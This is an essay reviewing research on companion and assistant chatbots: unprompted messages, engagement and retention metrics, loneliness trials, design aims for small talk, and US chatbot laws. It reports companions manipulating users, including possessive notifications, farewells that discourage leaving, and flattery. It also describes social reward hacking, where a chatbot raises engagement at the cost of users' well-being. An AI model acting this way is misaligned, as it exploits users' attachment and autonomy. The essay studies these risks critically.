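Some chatbots now start conversations themselves. Usefulness can justify an unrequested message from an assistant, such as a reminder. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a comparison of assistants and companions, found that companions can get in touch without any task because the relationship is the reason. Users can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message isn't meant to help with anything, so it is harder to say when it is unjustified.

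Some companions have built-in limits on when they contact users. N.E.K.O stops contacting users for a while after they say goodbye, and if someone turns down one of its games, it waits longer before inviting them to play again. Before sending a message, Miru checks whether the user has been active recently.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a companion chatbot that sent messages on its own initiative. The system was fairly selective. It expressed 441 of the more than 56,000 ideas it generated for unprompted messages, mostly because it held back thoughts on a theme it had just been discussing. Even so, users answered only 22.4 per cent of its 428 unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6 per cent of its ordinary replies. A lower rate is to be expected, because someone who has just written to a chatbot is already looking at the screen.

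A company that counts return visits may accept a low response rate, because messages cost very little to send and each reply brings back somebody who might not otherwise have opened the app that day.

Chen and Hiniker describe more troubling messages. One woman had told her companion on Character.AI about her boyfriend. When she visited his city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else, and adding "I could be better." Another participant suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. She also thought the companion might feel alive only when she talked to it, so the messages made her feel needed. The researchers recruited some participants through online communities and chose people with romantic attachments, so their experiences are weak evidence of how often this happens or of what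 casual users experience. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the design of five widely used companion apps and found many features that steer users against their own interests, and frequent use of rewards and other devices borrowed from games.

### Do return visits show enjoyment?

The best defence of training for engagement is that people come back. A hook can prolong a conversation by a minute and a half, but it can't easily make someone open the app three weeks later. Defenders argue that because people can delete the app or choose from plenty of alternatives, those who keep returning must be getting something they like, and researchers shouldn't tell them otherwise.

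Retention also has a practical advantage over conversation length as a training target, because a chatbot can say "Sleep well!" and still get credit if the user returns the next day. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that rewards retention in Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A model reads a completed conversation and predicts whether the user will come back, and the developers combine this prediction with other measures. They argue that people can't benefit from Ash unless they return to it, and they cite evidence that people who use it more see larger improvements in their symptoms of depression. This doesn't prove that Ash causes the improvement, since people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using it. But the developers are right that people have to return to benefit, and this applies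 to small talk too.

Chai's experiments test this more directly. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models that each predicted something different about the user, and followed new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
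| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The model that avoided replies people rejected raised retention about twice as much, but barely lengthened conversations. The difference in retention between these two models is about twice its combined margin of error, so it is probably real. Combining the two models' predictions seemed to raise retention a little more, but that difference could be chance.

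This supports part of the defence, since retention seems to reflect people's satisfaction with the replies better than conversation length does. But it also undermines Irvine and colleagues' initial assumption that longer conversations and return visits are signs of the same thing. A company that believed return visits were the better measure of satisfaction would have little reason to aim for long conversations as well.

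Return visits don't prove that people enjoy a chatbot. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but kept going back because the characters seemed lifelike. Another had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Both would have looked like satisfied customers while they stayed. The experiments on farewells suggest that a company can use at least one manipulative tactic without making people want to quit, so good retention doesn't rule out manipulation.

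A drop in visits can also be a good sign. 倔牛聊陪伴AI (2026), in *AI陪伴，聊天时间越长就越好吗？*, a Chinese commentary on whether longer chats with AI companions are better, imagines two elderly users. One chats for over an hour a day and hates to stop, while the other chats for about ten minutes, mentions a friend he lost touch with years ago, and decides to ring him. The first looks better in the company's figures. The commentator admits that the first man may really enjoy his hour and that the phone call may come to nothing, but the usage figures can't show which man is better off. If the second man and his friend start talking every evening, he may stop opening the app, and the company will count him as a lost customer.

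Unprompted messages further weaken the defence, which depends on people choosing to come back. A visit that starts with a notification is at least partly the company's doing. Someone who taps on "Hey, where are you?" may be pleased, worried or just clearing the notification. A company that cites return visits as evidence of enjoyment should at least report separately how many people came back without a message from the app.

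## What talking to chatbots does to people over weeks and months

To find out whether chatting to a machine leaves people better off, researchers have to ask them how they are doing before and after. Most have asked about loneliness, the feeling of having less company or closeness than one would like. Questionnaires cover things such as feeling left out or lacking companionship, so someone who sees people all day can still score high.

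The most informative studies are randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who talks to what. This should make the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researchers had them do.

### A fellow student or a chatbot

The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues, who included Elizabeth Dunn from the Starbucks experiment, ran a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, others texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

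The team designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in on people. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they found more empathy in Sam's messages than in the human partners'. Students were also in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing their sentence. But these small improvements didn't make them less lonely over the two weeks.

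Li thinks what is missing is the chance to give something back. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, who might have had a bad day too. This fits the idea that people benefit from small talk partly by listening to someone else, though the trial didn't test that separately. A fellow student can also do things unrelated to empathy, such as inviting you to a study group.

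At the end, a third of the students who had texted a person swapped contact details with that person, while very few kept chatting with Sam. The swaps are one of the few signs in this research that talk between strangers led to anything further, though they don't show that the students became friends.

The comparison was not quite fair to the chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start and had plenty of people around them. Dunn suggests that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. In her thesis on the same trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) wrote only that texting a peer "may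 be more effective".

The researchers also asked the human pairs to send at least one meaningful message a day, not just a greeting, so the students were getting to know each other, which goes beyond small talk.

### Short-term relief

Other experiments have found more benefit from chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues expected companions to help mainly by making people feel heard. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, they found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

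This finding may be compatible with Li's trial, in which a chatbot did no better than a journal. De Freitas and colleagues found temporary relief, while Li's team compared students' loneliness before the trial with their loneliness on day 15. A student could feel less lonely after every chat and still be as lonely on day 15 as before the trial.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than students who didn't. The study ran longer than most trials and is evidence of a real benefit. But if the other students got nothing instead, some of the improvement may have come from expecting the app to help or from setting aside time for themselves.

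In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or, as a comparison group, playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in how they felt about their social lives. Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

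With fewer than 80 people in each group, this trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its results make a large benefit or harm from three weeks of Replika unlikely, but provide little evidence about small ones. People who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike also tended to report that it had helped their relationships with friends and family. Their scores on a separate measure of social health showed no such pattern, so they may have been describing how they felt about the chatbot.

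### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices. About 84 per cent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

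The fourteen-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Time spent socialising was not significantly higher over the whole fortnight, but the gap between the groups widened as the days passed. Working hours and general mood didn't change noticeably.

The effect was small, at a tenth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so a repeat could easily turn out differently. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the fourteen-day group. Everyone also knew what they had given up, and people who have gone without something for two weeks may look for some benefit from it. But if that explained the result, they would probably have reported better moods as well,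 and they didn't.

Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less than the other group, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not statistically significant.

Part of what people regained may have been small everyday contact. When Zhao and colleagues asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7 per cent of the answers mentioned going to other people for help or company that the participants would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others brainstormed with colleagues. Such requests often lead to small talk. Someone who asks a colleague about a spreadsheet may well hear about the weekend too. If an assistant answers the question, neither conversation happens. Even an assistant that never makes small talk could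 therefore reduce how much of it happens in an office.

The trial can't confirm this, because the researchers counted people and hours but did not record what anyone talked about. A word with a neighbour and a long evening with a close friend each added one person to the count. More of the answers, 18.8 per cent, described seeking out more contact in general, such as staying longer in conversations. Another 9.2 per cent credited free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3 per cent reported little or no change.

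### Does it matter what the chatbot is like?

In one of the largest early trials, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked), which made nine groups.

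In one analysis, people who used voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed, and those given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But in an abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report that the experimental conditions had no significant effects. Because these differences depend on the analysis, they are not a good basis for choosing a design.

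The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and socialised less, even allowing for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. The researchers assigned the voices and topics, but not how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, so this finding is no better evidence of cause than a survey would be. People having a bad month may have talked longer because of it. Every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the slight fall in loneliness across the whole sample had anything to do with ChatGPT.

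Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's activity as it writes, v is the vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences it had never had and showed a strong interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses, and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about government policy. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

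In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. People found the moderate dose of 0.5 the most appealing, ahead of the full dose. Most engagingness ratings come from a single conversation, so they probably overstate how much people would enjoy a very friendly chatbot after a month.

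While the appeal faded, some signs of attachment grew. In weekly reports, participants said they felt sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended. Sadness rose in all groups, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. At the end they could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44 per cent did. Some of that is ordinary politeness, since people who had talked to a chatbot only once also said goodbye, but their odds were about half as high.

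A month with a friendlier chatbot made no discernible difference to emotional health or to social health, a measure combining loneliness and social connectedness. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were doing about as well as people who had talked to a chatbot only once, while the policy group was doing better, so the gap doesn't mean that the emotional conversations did harm. The comparison with people who had only one conversation is weaker than the others, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

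*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked at agreement rather than friendliness. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Those with the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one.

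Fortune (2026) quotes Epley, who studied conversations between commuters, as saying that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of "being known by another person". Some of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants might have disagreed, since those with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. But feeling understood by the chatbot did not make them feel better understood by anyone else. The researchers think people were less satisfied with human company because the chatbot had come so close to matching it. That explanation is plausible when people discuss arguments or career decisions, where a friend may disagree with them, but less so for small talk about the weather, where friends generally agree with them too.

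### People who already use companions

Surveys of existing users study people who mostly chose to use a chatbot, but they are vulnerable to reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots rather than the other way around. Suppose lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and everyone else scores 40. If only the lonely people start using companion chatbots, and the chatbots lower their scores to 55, users will still be much lonelier than non-users, and a survey taken at that point would make a helpful product look harmful.

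*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their conversations. Heavier use went with higher well-being overall, but people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. This gap was larger among people who were more willing to confide in a chatbot, whereas confiding in people usually goes with closeness and better well-being. The confiding result appeared when the researchers grouped people by their stated main reason for using chatbots, but not when they grouped them by how they described the relationship.

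Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to confide in them. This is plausible, because 18 per cent of the conversations with a high level of disclosure dealt with suicidal thoughts, which casual chat is unlikely to have caused.

Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) goes further than the paper. It describes people with few friends as feeling lonelier *after* seeking support from chatbots, but a single survey can't show whether their loneliness changed. It also says that heavy use was linked to poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the paper, heavy use was linked to higher well-being, if anything more strongly in that group.

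Surveying the same people several times is an improvement because researchers can see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for twelve months. Every four months, participants reported how emotionally isolated they felt and how often they used chatbots for social purposes, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Those purposes included companionship and advice on life decisions as well as regular social conversation.

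There is better evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The influence may run both ways, but the second result comes from a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

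In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers take this as support for displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. But they measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people became involved with chatbots before or after they began spending less time with others. Involvement at the first survey didn't directly predict well-being a year later. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people returned, mostly because the others had left the recruitment website, and those who returned had started out less happy and less involved than those who didn't.

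The designs complement one another, since each removes a different alternative explanation.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One survey (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Differences the researchers measured, such as age | Whether unhappy people simply seek out companions |
| Repeated surveys (Folk and Dunn) | That the supposed effect came before its cause | Anything else that changed in between, such as an illness |
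| Random choice between chatbots (Kirk and colleagues) | Earlier differences between the groups | Whether any of the chatbots is better than none |
| Random choice between a chatbot and another activity (Guingrich and Graziano) | Earlier differences, and the effect of having a daily routine | What happens to people who choose a companion themselves |
| Random choice of who stops (Zhao and colleagues) | Earlier differences, among people who already use AI | Which of its many uses made the difference |

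### Attachment and addiction

Researchers often describe heavy users as "attached" or "addicted". In a review, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues argue that the studies they examined don't justify either word. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, explains that attachment in psychology involves wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing on them for the confidence to explore, and being upset by separation. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as attachment. Problematic use means losing control, letting the habit crowd out more important things, or carrying on despite the harm.

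By this standard, Kirk and colleagues measured only part of attachment. They asked about sadness when conversations ended and about wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, which resemble two of the four parts. They also found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and called this a sign of dependency forming. But a person could fit that description after becoming slightly bored with the chatbot and slightly sadder about the end of the trial, without any loss of control.

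The review covered only 12 studies, some of them about robots, and the records of its original search had not survived. It shows that these studies haven't demonstrated attachment or addiction, but some users may still experience them. Some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, for example, wanted to leave a companion app but kept going back. One of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, also contains evidence of benefit. Ninety per cent of the students reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. But students disappointed by Replika would probably have stopped using it before the survey.

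### A trial of small talk

Almost no trial separates small talk from emotional support. Li's team built Sam to validate feelings, and Fang and colleagues' personal topics included what people were most grateful for. Kirk and colleagues offered emotions or policy as topics, but nothing light, such as the weekend. Guingrich and Graziano let people talk about anything, so some probably made small talk with Replika, but the results don't separate them from the rest. Surveys of companion users aren't much help either. In the second survey of Character.AI users, fewer than 3 per cent of those who still used chatbots described them as casual conversation partners.

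A trial that isolated small talk would randomly assign people to five groups for about three months:

- One group would make small talk with a chatbot several times a day, for a minute or two at a time. It would keep to light subjects, give no advice and not ask about feelings beyond an ordinary "how are you?"
- A second would spend the same time with the same model, which would offer emotional support.
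- A third would use the model for quizzes and word puzzles, to show what regular contact with a chatbot does without either kind of talk.
- A fourth would make small talk by text with another participant, whom they had never met.
- A fifth would carry on as usual.

Both chatbots that made conversation would need the same name, voice and memory, so that differences in character didn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of talk. Some people in the first group would bring up something painful. The chatbot would have to respond decently, and the researchers should still count those people in their original group, because moving them would undo the random assignment. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in could read a sample of conversations to check that those intended as small talk were in fact small talk.

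The trial would have to be large. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people. If small talk with a chatbot changed loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, as much as giving up ChatGPT did, the trial would need roughly 1,570 people per group. Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start would reduce this to about 565 per group if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.8.

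The researchers should measure mood straight after some of the chats, and loneliness at the start and end of the trial and three months later. They should also count small contacts with other people, which the existing trials have missed. Participants could carry clickers like the ones Sandstrom and Dunn used, with separate buttons for greetings, chats and requests for help. If people who chatted to a machine began greeting their neighbours more or less often, the clicker counts would show it long before a loneliness questionnaire did. The trial should recruit people who live alone and seldom go out, as well as students and office workers, because someone who already chats to a dozen people a day has little to gain from one more.

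## What a chatbot should aim at in small talk

Developers can't wait for a trial like that before deciding how a chatbot should answer someone who mentions the rain. They could aim for the user's enjoyment, resemblance to good human small talk, a better social life for the user over time, or plain civility without trying to build a relationship. The same reply often serves all four aims, but when it doesn't, a chatbot trained for one can do badly on the others.

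### The user's enjoyment

There is a good case for aiming at enjoyment. A chat has arguably succeeded if the user enjoyed it, and the user knows best whether they did. Defenders of companion chatbots can add that some users would otherwise have spent the evening alone. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, mostly worry about relationships with AI, but they accept part of this case. They write that AI companions can ease loneliness through consistent, tailored support, and that some users describe them as a form of social support.

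Kirk and colleagues worry that a chatbot can earn good ratings in ways that don't serve the user. AI safety researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well by means its designers never intended, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clear up. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which a chatbot uses social cues to shape what people want or how they see things, raising a short-term score such as conversation length or ratings at the expense of their well-being. Flattery is the obvious example. Kirk and colleagues also quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to love something that is always there and "never criticises you". People probably do enjoy this, but it leaves out much of what friends do for each other.

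Enjoyment is also an unreliable measure if the chatbot can change what people enjoy. Developers usually treat users' tastes as fixed. If conversation changes those tastes, a chatbot trained to maximise users' total enjoyment over many evenings can give people what they already like, or it can shift their tastes towards something easier to supply, such as company that always agrees, and the ratings would look equally good either way.

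Kirk and colleagues therefore argue for "socioaffective alignment", which means fitting a system to people's goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. There is little evidence that small talk changes anyone's tastes, but the people who grew slightly less satisfied with human company after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot may be an example.

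### Likeness to good human small talk

Ramnauth and colleagues took human small talk as their model when they built an observer to keep a chatbot's replies brief and light. Human conventions are a sensible starting point because they solve problems that enjoyment ratings can miss, such as how to let people leave a conversation without giving offense. Developers can also check a chatbot's replies against human examples when there is no single right reply.

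A chatbot that copied people faithfully would have to invent a personal life, such as a weekend in the mountains. People also boast and fish for compliments, so developers have to choose which habits to copy. Imitating people is a more defensible target if the chatbot copies conversational habits, such as short turns and relevant questions, without inventing personal details.

Even greetings and jokes may encourage people to treat a chatbot as a person. According to research that Kirk and colleagues review, people respond socially to a technology if it gives social cues like these and seems to be a source of messages rather than just a channel for them. A chatbot that greets a user meets both conditions.

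### The user's social life

Small talk keeps people on good terms with neighbours and colleagues, so one could judge a chatbot by whether its users keep up those relationships. On this view, a chatbot would have failed if its users drifted away from everyone they knew, even if they enjoyed talking to it every night and said so in surveys.

Kirk and colleagues come closest to holding this view, but they present it as a set of dilemmas. A chatbot can please people now or help them towards what they want in the long run. It can help people make choices, but it may also influence them so much that the choices are no longer quite their own. It can also keep people company, but they may come to prefer its company to that of other people. The researchers tie these dilemmas to three needs that psychologists consider basic: feeling competent, acting freely and feeling connected to others. They don't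 claim that people should always choose human company over a chatbot's.

A developer would find this target hard to use. Social lives change slowly and for many reasons, and the trials so far have found only small effects. Less contact can also be a good thing, such as when someone stops seeing a bullying relative. A chatbot that pursued the target during a conversation would be tiresome. Asking "Have you thought of ringing a friend?" is giving unasked advice, and it could be cruel to someone who has just lost a friend.

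### Civility without a relationship

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants chatbots to avoid seeming like people. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), he worries that people will believe in conscious AI so strongly that they campaign for its rights and even citizenship. He calls the debate over whether AI can be conscious a distraction, because he thinks the illusion is what matters in the near term. He asks for AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and doesn't claim to have feelings such as guilt or jealousy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

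Suleyman's idea extends easily to small talk, though he isn't writing about it. A chatbot could agree that it's a nice day and ask how the user's day is going, but it couldn't say it had missed them. TechRadar's *AI that seems conscious is coming* quotes Suleyman as wanting AI to be "a helpful companion", so he might allow more warmth than the strictest version of this target. IBM reports a plainer view from Rossi, who calls AI "just an assistant, or an agent".

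Plain civility is attractive because it gives users courtesy and requires little of them in return. They also have less to lose when a company changes or withdraws the product. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of heartbreak among users of AI companions after policy changes, and of grief when services closed.

Restraint mainly disadvantages people with little other company, who have the most to gain from a chatbot that remembers them. It may also fail to prevent attachment. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work for months on ELIZA, a very simple chatbot he wrote in the 1960s, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. One can share Suleyman's dislike of false claims about feelings without sharing his fear of AI rights, which concerns the separate question of how society should treat machines.

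### Is it paternalistic?

The last two targets are open to the complaint that developers are deciding for adults how much companionship they should have and from whom. If a widower prefers an hour with a chatbot to an hour at a club, a developer who tries to change that is putting its idea of a good life above his. The complaint has some force even for minors. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill on children's use of companion chatbots, arguing that the state couldn't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

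If a chatbot has helped to form a preference, deferring to it may not be the same as respecting the person. Kirk and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that systems should help users notice patterns that they "would not reflectively endorse" if they were aware of them. This makes the user's own considered judgment the standard. But anyone can claim to know what a user would think on reflection, and Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence.

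Much of the dispute goes away in small talk once we distinguish removing pressure from adding it. A chatbot doesn't override anyone by replying "sleep well" to someone who wants to go to bed, and neither does a company by declining to send "I miss you" notifications. A chatbot that tells the widower to join a club overrides him slightly, unless he asked for encouragement, in which case it is doing what he wanted. Developers could therefore offer settings for bedtimes, memory and reminders to ring people, and avoid nudging the widower if he doesn't use them.

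### Companions, assistants and care-home robots

People mostly open an assistant to get something done, so plain civility is a reasonable default for its small talk. A companion chatbot has more reason to aim at enjoyment, because its users come to enjoy themselves. Some people also spend more of their evenings using it, so its developer has more reason to find out what happens to their social lives.

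The two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart. Kirk and colleagues identify three common features of close relationships: each party affects the other, neither is easily replaced, and past meetings influence later ones. They expect people's interactions with chatbots to seem more like such relationships when the chatbots remember users and act on their behalf. A person's relationship with an assistant that remembers a year of their news could have all three features, whatever its maker calls it. Developers would be safer deciding what a chatbot should aim at based on how a person uses it than on how the company advertises it.

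A robot in a care home raises different problems. Alex, the imaginary resident who wanted to chat about the weekend, may not have chosen the robot and may not be able to leave the room. Staff might also spend less time with him because the robot seems to be keeping him company. The home should first check that visits and chats with staff haven't fallen, and only then whether he likes the robot. Alex should still be allowed to enjoy it, because for someone who spends most afternoons alone, a remembered joke could be worth a small risk of attachment.

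California's rules for companion chatbots could apply to such a robot. The law exempts stand-alone voice devices that don't sustain a relationship, according to the law firm Skadden's guide, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). A robot that remembered Alex from one day to the next might not qualify for that exemption. Legislators have been stricter about children's devices. DanvilleSanRamon reports a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s.

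### What companies say they aim at

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced pop-up reminders during long sessions, with a question about whether it's a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

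This works well for someone with lab results to understand, but it is of little use for someone who came to chat and has no task to finish. OpenAI also looks at whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes that satisfied users will subscribe long term. For small talk, return visits may be the only one of these measures that applies, and they don't prove that people enjoy the chatbot. OpenAI partly addresses this with rules against replies that steer users away from their friends.

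Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they do us good, not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

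These are statements of intent, and neither company has published a measure that would show whether its chatbot's small talk meets them.

### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. New York requires operators to tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from operators who break the law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

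In California, operators have to tell users that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Neither law limits how hard a chatbot may try to keep an adult talking. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version of SB 243 that would have required operators to take reasonable steps against "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", but the final law has no such rule. Read literally, the draft would have covered ordinary small talk, since even "how was your day?" encourages a response.

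Newer laws go much further for under-18s. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

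- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- giving praise that is out of proportion to the context

Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off by default, and children get up to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and over, operators can provide memory if they have effective safeguards.

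The rule on praise suits small talk because anyone can judge from a transcript whether praise is excessive for a haircut. A June draft had instead defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's wishes with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Readers would need the company's data to judge the effect on engagement.

The governor signed New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to almost any chatbot that can hold a conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. Operators may not let these chatbots flatter minors, offer them personal opinions or imply a personal relationship with them. The chatbots also may not ask minors unprompted questions about their emotions, or use personal matters they mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago.

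The New York law comes close to limiting chatbots to plain civility with teenagers. If a fifteen-year-old mentions a maths exam on Tuesday, a chatbot that asks on Thursday how it went would probably break the rule on memory. Whether "how are you?" counts as an unprompted question about emotions is less clear. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' group, complained that an earlier version of the bill covered standard AI functions unrelated to companionship.

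The trials of chatbots and loneliness mostly recruited adults and university students, so legislators had little evidence on whether a chatbot does harm or good by asking a teenager about an exam. They may reasonably have decided to accept a duller chatbot for the sake of safety. But the same restrictions would be harder to justify for adults.

### Measuring a turn

Whatever the target, developers need criteria that somebody can check. In a single turn, small talk should be short and free of unasked advice.

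An auditor can measure length by counting the words the chatbot sends before the user writes again, then dividing by the number of words in the user's last message. This way, a developer can't improve the score by splitting a long reply into four short ones. A chatbot that answered "yeah" to everything could still get a perfect score, so the auditor should also check what share of replies would make sense only as an answer to the user's particular remark. That share shouldn't be 100 per cent, because "okay" is sometimes the right answer.

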